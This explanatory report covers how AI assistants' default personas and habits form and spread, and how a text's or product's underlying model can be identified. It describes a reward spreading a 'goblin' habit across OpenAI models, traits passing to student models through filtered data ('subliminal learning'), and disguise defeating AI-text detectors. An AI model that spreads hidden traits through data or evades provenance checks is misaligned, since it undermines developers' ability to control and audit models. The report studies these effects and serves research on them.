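Later training can also make a model less like the others. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model but scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits in the census, which made V3.2 the third most unusual of the 105 models. Much of the difference came from V3.2 sampling more widely, but it still shows that a shared base doesn't determine a model's defaults. Outsiders can't check which training stage matters most for the leading closed models.

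### The default persona

Researchers can also look for the default persona inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, searched these activations for a direction that separates the ordinary assistant from other characters. They studied the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B (Google), Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) and Llama 3.3 70B (Meta).

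Lu and colleagues told each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role under five different system prompts. They used another model to filter out answers that weren't in character, then averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from roles like bard and ghost to roles like consultant and reviewer, with the default assistant near the consultant end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the roles. Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities.

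The order of the roles along the main direction was very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair. Three companies' models therefore distinguish assistant-like characters from other characters in much the same way. But their default assistants differ. The traits closest to Gemma's default included "calm" and "methodical", while Qwen's included "pensive" and "educational" and Llama's included "patient" and "supportive". The models also diverged on less important directions. On the third direction, Gemma's ordering of the roles had almost nothing in common with the other two models' orderings. The study covers only three models, all with published weights, so it can't show how alike Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are.

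The distinction seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues fed the Gemma base model answers that the post-trained version had written, and found nearly identical directions in its activations. This doesn't show that the base model had an assistant persona of its own, because it only processed the characters' answers and didn't generate them. But it does suggest that models learn a common set of characters from pretraining on human text, and that post-training at different companies selects similar ones.

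Even one model's assistant may differ between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B and compared each language's axis with the English one. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so noise can't account for the gap.

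Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621, even though it is common online and a Chinese company made the model. Yoo and colleagues translated all the prompts with a model and had no human check the translations, which could have affected the results for rarer languages. The effect they measured on behavior was also modest. When they pushed the model away from its assistant persona, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful answers by 2.1 percentage points. Still, a similarity measured in English may not hold for people who use the same products in Swahili.

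### How a habit spreads: OpenAI's goblins

Training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's defaults far beyond those examples. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned models to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, using only multiple-choice questions. The preference carried over to topics left out of training and to answers the models wrote in their own words. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer expressed it. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training the models further only to recognize which answer expressed each side restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly intact.

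OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case of spreading, in which the models behind ChatGPT began putting goblins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked its output for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

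Mentions of "goblin" were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in ChatGPT's other responses.

The system prompt never mentioned goblins, so staff looked at training. They compared answers to the same task that did and didn't use creature words, and found that the reward for the Nerdy style favored the ones that did in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

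The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as training went on, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop. The reward favored playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model produced more of them. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model still more likely to mention goblins. Staff found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

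OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although the Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, the model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI used the instructions for Codex, its coding tool, to tell the model to avoid them.

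The company doesn't report retraining a model without the suspect reward, which would be the strongest test of its explanation. However, the reward scores, the matching rise outside the Nerdy setting and the contents of the fine-tuning data are all consistent with it. A reward meant for one small group of users changed how the company's models wrote for everyone, and the habit outlasted the product feature that caused it.

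### Learning from another model's outputs

Reusing a model's answers as training examples is a form of distillation, which can also happen between companies. In the simplest version, a teacher model answers a large set of prompts and a student model learns to imitate the text. If the developer has access to the teacher's probabilities, the student can also learn how likely the teacher was to choose each alternative word. In an increasingly common variant, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word.

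Developers distil a strong "teacher" model by training a "student" model on its answers, which are cheaper than expert human ones and can pass on useful skills. But the student also learns the teacher's habitual phrases, metaphors and refusals unless someone filters them out. Two students of one teacher can therefore share defaults even if their base models are unrelated. A narrow choice of teachers can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues' Think model lost 78% of its variety on a set of questions about contested values after learning from only two teachers.

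Less obviously, a student can pick up a preference from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard outputs containing anything except numbers and separators, and train the student on the rest. The student never sees the prompt, but when asked for its favorite animal, it says "cat" more often than before training.

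Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting as the same model. The teacher's weights then differ from the student's only by the changes that gave it a preference for cats. Training the student to match any of the teacher's outputs, even numbers, tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, and the student picks up some of the preference. When the models have separate origins, the same adjustment may be unrelated to cats, and in their tests the preference did not transfer.

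Nief and colleagues think the effect comes largely from one fine-tuning method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In their tests, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, the preference transferred best at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% without it.

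In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that preferences transferred in Pythia, a family of smaller open research models, even when training updated all the weights rather than only a LoRA adapter. Preferences also transferred between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, so neither LoRA nor a shared base is strictly necessary.

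A shared base still makes a large difference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the comparison group, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did so, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and a different family, OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. These models had between 160 million and about a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial assistants, and it isn't clear which results carry over to larger models.

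Tang and colleagues also found that number frequencies alone can produce some of the transfer. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A preference for an animal seems to change how often a model produces certain numbers, and the student can pick up that change without any hidden message in the sequence.

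For deployed products, ordinary distillation is probably the more important route, since it can transfer a teacher's visible habits whether or not the two models share a base. Subliminal learning matters mainly when developers try to filter a trait out of the training data. OpenAI filtered out creature words, but in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, a preference for an animal passed to the student even after a filter had removed every mention of that animal. If a company trains a new model on answers from a related older one, deleting the word "goblin" may not fully remove the preference for goblins.

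## Telling which model wrote a text

Models that agree on "oak" can still be easy to tell apart, because a text of several hundred words contains hundreds of other choices. A classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort texts, can combine small differences in these choices, even if no single difference would identify a model.

Suppose two models both compare time to a river in 90% of their answers. That comparison doesn't help identify which model wrote an answer. But suppose the models also have many minor habits, such as opening with "certainly" or putting key terms in bold, and each habit appears in 60% of model A's answers and 40% of model B's. Seeing one habit multiplies the odds in favor of A by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and not seeing it divides them by 1.5. If the two models are equally likely to start with, a classifier's guesses improve as it checks more habits.

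| Habits checked | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

This assumes that the habits are independent. In practice they overlap (a model that uses many lists may also use a lot of bold type), so a real classifier needs more of them. The shared river metaphor adds no evidence about which model wrote the text, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from the other habits.

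### Five assistants

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on 1,000 new ones from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

To find out which features distinguish the models, the researchers removed parts of the text and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy was still 88.9% after they removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, so word choice carries most of the information. For example, ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". Layout also helps identify the model. Accuracy was 73.1% when they kept only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, and replaced all the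 words with a placeholder.

They also had another model rewrite the answers. Accuracy was 91.4% for paraphrases, 91.8% for translations into Chinese and 58.1% for one-paragraph summaries. Again they trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text, so these figures measure how much information about the source model survives rewriting. The original classifier might do much worse. Accuracy probably fell more for summaries because they lose much of an answer's length, detail and order of points, which paraphrases and translations keep.

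Qiu and colleagues concluded that different models may say similar things in different words, but models also differ in which details they include. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the same pictures. A classifier correctly identified which of four models wrote a caption 99.5% of the time. With three models, it was right 92.9% of the time when given only keywords from the captions. Much of the difference between models was lost when an image generator drew new pictures from the captions. A classifier given only those pictures identified the caption's source at most 50% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

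Instructions to write like someone else don't seem to remove a model's style either. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated human reviewers, and their reviews still formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map. (Such maps can mislead, as the one of time metaphors did.)

Much of an assistant's fingerprint comes from its post-training examples, which mattered far more than the base model in experiments by Sun and colleagues. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on answers from Llama's assistant and the other on answers from Gemma's. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

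### Natural fingerprints

Two models trained on identical data can still be told apart. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained small base models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens and changed one thing at a time. They call the resulting differences natural fingerprints because nobody introduced them deliberately.

| What differed between the models | Number of models | Accuracy | Guessing |
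|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and much else (public models) | 6 | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Size only | 3 | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Random seed only | 3 | 46.1% | 33.3% |

The random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Varying just one of these also left a detectable difference. Small early differences in the weights change the effect of all later training, so two runs end up with slightly different word frequencies.

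The effect of the seed is real but of little practical use. The classifier was right only 46% of the time, and it needed a million example texts from each model to do that. When Suzuki and colleagues trained models on up to a trillion tokens, the fingerprints faded as training went on. Commercial models have much stronger fingerprints because they also differ in data, size and post-training.

### From families to near-copies

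A classifier needs more evidence to make finer distinctions between models. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues call this fingerprint resolution in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026). They took one model from each of eight families, collected answers to 799 prompts, and trained a simple classifier on the answers' layout, grammar, word choice and embeddings. Then they altered the answers and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell.

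| Version of the answers | Accuracy (guessing: 12.5%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% |
| Surface cues removed, such as formatting and punctuation | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then surface cues removed | 55.9% |

Removing surface cues cut accuracy from 52% to 26% for layout and punctuation features, but only from 80% to 68% for word choice. Accuracy also rose with length. For the most heavily altered text, it went from 22% to 27% with 50 words, depending on which part of the answer they came from, to about 50% with the full text of the same long answers.

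They then compared closely related models in pairs, so that guessing would be right half the time.

| Pair | Relation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Same family, different sizes | 61.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 | Same family | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | Teacher and distilled student | 74.6% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Teacher and distilled student | 99.6% |

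The most fine-grained test compared a base model with versions of it adapted to mathematics with LoRA at several strengths. Using word choice alone, the classifier distinguished the adapted versions from the original about 60% of the time for a Llama model and 70% for a Qwen model. It distinguished versions with neighboring strengths only 52% and 57% of the time, respectively.

Ancestry is therefore a poor predictor of how easily a classifier can separate two models. The two Llama sizes were harder to tell apart than any teacher-student pair. This is consistent with the evidence that students inherit their teachers' habits, since a student can differ noticeably from its teacher and still resemble it more than it resembles any other model. A test for ancestry has to compare the student with other models as well as with its teacher.

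### New versions and unknown models

These tests are easier than real cases because the classifier chooses from a short list that always contains the right answer, and it has usually been trained on plenty of text from the same versions of the models. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) retested Sun and colleagues' method on five model families. Accuracy was 99.6% when the kind of text and the model versions were both familiar, 95.0% on new kinds of text, 72.0% on newer versions, and 65.3% when both were new. The drop on newer versions suggests that a fingerprint can go out of date within a few releases. Ko and colleagues' own method, which learns how each family writes and not only what separates the families, reached 84.3% on newer versions and 74.3% when both were new.

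If the true source isn't on the list of candidate models, the classifier still assigns the text to one of them. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to ChatGPT.

The latest general-purpose models can name the lab behind a text without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 labs, then asked other models to name the source of each text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only 35.1% of texts from the other eight labs. It named the exact model for just one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

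The three best detectors each wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Kimi K3 may have been trained on Claude's answers, or the detectors may name a familiar model when they can't identify a new one. A misattribution like this isn't enough to establish where a model came from.

### Did a machine write it at all?

When models write alike, it is harder to tell which model wrote a text but easier to tell that a machine wrote it. Suppose every model uses a certain stock phrase in 60% of its answers, and people use it in 20% of theirs. Seeing the phrase triples the odds that a machine rather than a person wrote the text, but it doesn't help distinguish one model from another.

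*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) collected 10,272 published stories by human authors, inferred a writing prompt from each, and had five models write their own versions. It ignored style and recorded narrative choices, such as whether a story uses flashbacks or states its moral. Using only these choices, a classifier achieved an F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, of 93.2% at separating human from machine stories, but 68.4% at identifying which of the six sources (humans or one of the five models) wrote a story. Some of this gap is expected because choosing among six options is harder than choosing between two. But the models' stories also formed a tight cluster, away from the more varied human ones. Models tended to over-explain their themes and keep to a single tidy plot. To tell the models apart, the classifier relied on smaller habits, such as GPT's use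 of gossip to advance the plot.

If models share tells, a detector trained on text from some models should recognize text from others, and it often does, though not reliably. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) trained separate detectors on essays by different OpenAI models. The detectors trained on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini mostly worked on essays by the other models in that group, scoring the machine essay higher than the human one in more than 80% of random pairs, and often in more than 90%. They did poorly on o4-mini and GPT-5, but a detector trained on essays from all the models recognized each model's essays well.

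GPT-5 was also harder to detect in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026), where a detector that had not trained on any of the three models tested scored 89.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 92.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 68.9% on GPT-5. But how hard a model is to detect depends on the detector. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), one detector missed 23.3% of texts by OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2, while another missed only 3.4%. The first detector did better on DeepSeek V3.2, missing 0.8% of texts compared with the second's 3.5%.

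A change of subject can hurt the detection of machine text more than a change of model. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers against five open models. On familiar kinds of questions, one detector rated the machine text as more likely to be machine-written than the human text in 98% to 99% of pairs, whichever model wrote it. On a different collection of questions, another detector performed close to chance for all five models. When Ko and colleagues tried to identify which model wrote a text, a new model version hurt performance much more than a new subject did. We would expect this difference if new models keep the traits that models share but change their individual ones, although the experiments used different models and methods.

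The best current detectors are very accurate on unaltered text. In Desai and colleagues' tests, a commercial detector, Pangram 4.1, and a general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Carbon, each caught 97% of fully machine-written documents. Of 9,687 English texts that the researchers trusted to be human-written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. (One of the researchers works for Pangram.) Detectors can fail when text is deliberately disguised. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports a test in which disguise lowered the average score of seven detection systems from 0.64 to −0.01, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

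### False accusations

A detector's positive results are less reliable when a larger share of the texts are human. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by machines, with a detector that catches 97% of machine essays. It will correctly flag about 97 essays, but it may also wrongly flag some of the 900 written by people.

| Human essays wrongly flagged | Students falsely accused | Share of all accusations |
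|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09 on average | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9 | 8% |
| 8% | 72 | 43% |

Real error rates cover this whole range and more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, all by non-native English speakers. One detector flagged almost none of the manuscripts and another flagged all of them. Several of the worst used old methods that treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, so these figures don't describe the best commercial tools.

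The researchers also had versions of the same manuscripts that professional human editors had corrected. Editing lowered one detector's false alarms from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The authors and the content were the same, so the detectors were responding to style. (One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing.)

Researchers disagree about whether detectors are biased against non-native speakers. Hao notes that a well-known 2023 study by Liang and colleagues found this bias in many public detectors but used a small dataset. Later work on a larger dataset, Hao adds, found that carefully built detectors can avoid the bias. Park and colleagues' results don't settle the question because they had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers. Detectors can do very well in a narrow setting with suitable training data. In *Students' Statistics Writing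 Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier mistook none of the older student reports in its test set for machine text.

Models learned their shared formal, orderly style from people, and people who still write that way are more likely to have their work mistaken for a model's. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites research in which literature reviews were especially prone to such false alarms, probably because they are formulaic, and another study in which the false alarm rate exceeded 8% for some types of journal.

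The risk grows if people adopt phrases from the models they use. In the example above, a phrase that appears in 60% of machine texts and 20% of human ones triples the odds of a machine author. If human use rises to 40%, the phrase multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and a detector that still triples them will accuse too many people. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites work on AI-induced change in scientific English. But when a word that chatbots often use becomes more common in published papers, it is hard to know whether researchers picked it up or had a chatbot edit their prose. Tells can also weaken as models change. Russell and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models, so a reader who still treats the dash as proof of a machine author will mostly accuse people who write with dashes themselves.

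A literary dispute shows how hard it is to apply average error rates to one person. In May 2026, a writer whose story later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked. The charge of misconduct didn't hold up. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early, since the newest models are good at detecting AI writing. They may be right about the models, but they measured false alarm rates on ordinary human writing. People are more likely to check a text that sounds machine-written, and false alarms are probably more common among such texts.

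### A draft from one assistant, edited by another

If a student asks ChatGPT for an essay, rewrites parts of it, and has Claude polish the result, there is no single right answer to which model wrote it. A classifier trained to name one model will still name one.

Traces of ChatGPT could survive the editing. Modarres and colleagues' classifier still identified the original source 71.9% of the time after a complete paraphrase. But the same model had paraphrased every text in that test, so the classifier could learn to adjust for that model's style. Identifying the source would be harder if the editing assistant were unknown.

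Claude could also leave traces in text it edits, though editing gives a model less room for its own habits. When Modarres and colleagues asked models to rewrite a supplied passage, the classifier identified the rewriter only 35.9% of the time, compared with 95.3% for arguments and advice. The rate ranged from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 12.5% for GPT-4.1, which is no better than guessing. In *Beyond Via* (2026), classifiers did somewhat better with research abstracts that different models had polished. They picked the right model out of two about 80% to 90% of the time, and out of four about 60%.

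It is probably easier to tell that a machine was involved, because the two assistants share many tells and Claude's editing may not remove those ChatGPT left. The student's own contribution is harder to judge. Hao writes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify text of mixed origin. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized machine prose in 96.5% of Desai and colleagues' fully machine-written documents, but 81.2% of those where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose.

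Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The benchmarks in that study count a text as machine prose if a model has edited it at all, even if the edits changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. A student who wrote the whole essay and asked Claude to fix the commas could therefore get opposite verdicts from two detectors that are both working as intended. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) warns that light polishing can lead a detector to label a person's work as entirely machine-written. Hao recommends also looking at keystroke logs or recordings of the writing session, which can show whether the student composed the essay or pasted it in. This is usually what the school wants to know.

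## Tracing a product to the model underneath

A teacher may only want to know what wrote one essay, but a regulator, competitor or business customer is more likely to ask which model a product runs on and where that model came from. Attributing a model to a lineage means identifying the earlier models it was derived from. People use lineage attribution to make three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

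| Claim | Example | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The product runs model A | Two toys that reportedly ran on GPT-4o mini | The operator's settings, bills or request logs |
| The model was derived from A's weights | Cogito v2.1, from DeepSeek-V3-Base | The weights of both models, or training records |
| The model was trained on A's outputs | Olmo 3 Think, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | The training data, or records of large-scale queries to A |

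When A's owner fixes a flaw, a company that adapted A's weights still has to repair its own version. Using published weights also raises licensing questions, while training on a closed model's answers may breach that model's terms of service.

Outsiders can rarely get direct evidence of which model underlies a product, so they compare behavior. Two copies of one model should behave almost identically, and a derived model should resemble its parent more than it resembles unrelated models. But a model trained on another model's outputs also picks up its habits, so a resemblance can fit more than one explanation.

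### A provenance test, step by step

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test of whether one model derives from another. The tester only needs to be able to prompt the models.

The tester first draws a set of short random prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be". Each model receives every prompt, and the tester records the single token it is most likely to produce next. The similarity of models f and g is then

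μ(f, g) = (prompts on which f and g give the same token) / (all prompts)

No fixed value of μ proves descent. Heavy fine-tuning can make a child model match its parent less often, and unrelated models sometimes match by coincidence. The tester therefore compares the suspect with several control models, which resemble the candidate parent in purpose but have no known relation to the suspect, and runs one hypothesis test for each control. If the suspect matches the candidate significantly more often than it matches *every* control, the tester concludes that it derives from the candidate.

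Suppose the suspect product matches the candidate model on 40 of 100 prompts and the closest control model on 25. If the true match rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the candidate's favor would occur about 1% of the time. With 400 and 250 matches out of 1,000 prompts, the gap would almost never occur by chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Precision was 90% to 95%, so 5% to 10% of the pairs it flagged as parent and child were false positives. Recall was 80% to 90%, so it missed 10% to 20% of the true pairs. These are good results for such a simple test, but the models were much smaller than commercial assistants.

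Models trained on similar data can agree without a common ancestor, as Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge, so controls that are too unlike the suspect will make unrelated models look related. The score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent, and it may not even distinguish a parent from a sibling. If we tested Cogito against R1 using controls from unrelated families, we would expect a positive result, although both models simply started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Finally, the test assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to evade it.

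### Shared wrong answers

Teachers who suspect copying look for shared mistakes, since two students who know the material will give the same correct answers anyway. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) built a provenance test on the same principle. They searched multiple-choice tests for questions where the source model chooses the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, prefers it by a wide margin, and unrelated models rarely choose it. They then gave the suspect system the same questions to see whether it chose the same wrong options.

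In one example, selecting the questions made it easier to tell a related model from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B's assistant version gave the same answer as its base model 32 times. Qwen3-1.7B, which shares the brand name but isn't derived from Qwen2.5-7B, did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method recognized 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. Like the earlier test, it assumes no deliberate evasion. It also requires the source model's probabilities as well as its answers.

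Overlap on ordinary questions is harder to interpret. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports a pair of models with an agreement score of 0.9987 on wrong answers, which means they shared nearly all of them. The researchers say they know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Separate training runs seem very unlikely to produce such a close match. But we can't tell from the score alone whether one model is a renamed copy of the other, whether both are light adaptations of a third, or whether two product names led to the same model during the test. A pair like this is a good candidate for a provenance test.

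### Fingerprints from single words

Bruckner (2026) begins *One Token Is Enough* by noting that many businesses reach models through resellers, which could save money by substituting a cheaper model. The paper cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that didn't fit the published weights.

Bruckner sent 165 models ten short requests, such as naming a random color or flipping a coin, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each of the 40 combinations of request and language 30 times, and the whole test cost $34.44. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47, Llama 3.3 tended to return 53, and GPT-4o varied among 42, 37 and 57. Parikh's census used similar requests to show how much models agree, while Bruckner's fingerprint uses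 the remaining differences in how often each model gives each answer, across many requests and languages.

To compare two models, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the two models' answer probabilities, p and q, to get a midpoint m, and then measures how far each model is from it:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when two models give each answer with the same probability and 1 when they have no answer in common. If one model always says 42 and another splits evenly between 42 and 47, the divergence is 0.31. The fingerprint distance is the average divergence over all the requests. It was typically 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

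The distance between models can be used to test their lineage. Bruckner gave each model the family label of its nearest neighbor, and the label was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. The chance rate is that high because a few families, such as Qwen, have many members. Some of the errors come from a catch-all category of 17 models from unrelated companies, only about one of which was labeled correctly. Accuracy among the other models was about 66%. These results are strong evidence that models in the same family tend to resemble each other, but a nearest neighbor is only weak evidence of any one model's family.

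A customer can also use distance to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. They take one fingerprint from a source they trust and another from the service, and accept the service if the distance between the two is below a threshold. A stricter threshold lets in fewer substitutes but rejects more honest services. At the threshold where the rates of these two errors matched, both were 7.3% (the equal error rate). If 50 of 1,000 services secretly ran a substitute, a check at that threshold would catch about 46 of them and wrongly reject 69 honest ones. Real checks would probably do worse, because the same model served by two hosts was typically 0.227 apart. Bruckner's substitutes were also mostly unrelated models, and a compressed copy or an older version would be harder to catch.

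Writer, a US company, markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its fingerprint was only 0.141 from that of an open Qwen model, about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. This is consistent with Palmyra running Qwen's weights or a lightly adapted version of them. Bruckner calls the finding a statistical deviation and does not allege fraud, and a search of more than 13,000 pairs for odd matches is likely to turn up some coincidences.

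Cogito v2.1 came out closest to three DeepSeek models, which matches its documented origin. But an Nvidia model documented as a descendant of Llama 3.3 came out closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training can overwrite the signal of a model's origin. Sun and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, since Llama and Gemma became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT conversations. A test of behavior may therefore identify the models that generated the training data instead of the base model.

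### Looking inside the weights

Investigators who have the weights can do better. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, fingerprint a model by its internal signs of refusal. They give the model harmful and harmless requests and record its activations at the last token of each prompt. In each layer, they subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction. They average these directions over the middle layers to get the fingerprint, and compare fingerprints by cosine similarity.

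Models with separate origins had similarities very close to zero. Compressed copies scored 0.97 or more against their parents, and even models made by merging two others scored 0.67 to 0.79. Xu and Sheng correctly matched all 76 derived models to their base families, out of six possible families.

The perfect score applies to popular public models that were changed fairly gently, through compression, add-on adapters, fine-tuning or merging. Pruning, which deletes part of a network, lowered similarity much more. A pruned Llama scored only about 0.3 against other models derived from the same Llama. A Llama derivative that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's answers scored 0.53 to 0.63 against the unpruned ones, which is lower than usual but still high enough to reveal its Llama ancestry. Removing a model's safety training lowered its similarity to the original to about 0.5.

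In a separate comparison on 48 derived models, two other methods that read the weights also scored 100%, while two that tried to get a secret answer through prompts scored 52% and 58%. Access to the weights seems to matter more than the particular method. But the owners of closed models don't publish their weights, so an outsider would need the company's cooperation or perhaps a court order.

### How users identified Composer 2

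On March 19, 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing software. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* called it "frontier-level at coding" and attributed its gains over earlier versions to the company's "first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining must start from an existing model, but the launch post didn't identify one, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) notes.

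The same day, a user called Fynn was experimenting with the setting that determines where Cursor sends its requests, and saw that the name of the requested model ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Fynn took this to mean Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, with added reinforcement learning, and advised Cursor to "at least rename the model ID". Çelebi's *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5* (2026) reproduces Fynn's post. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model, but Fynn's post is better documented.

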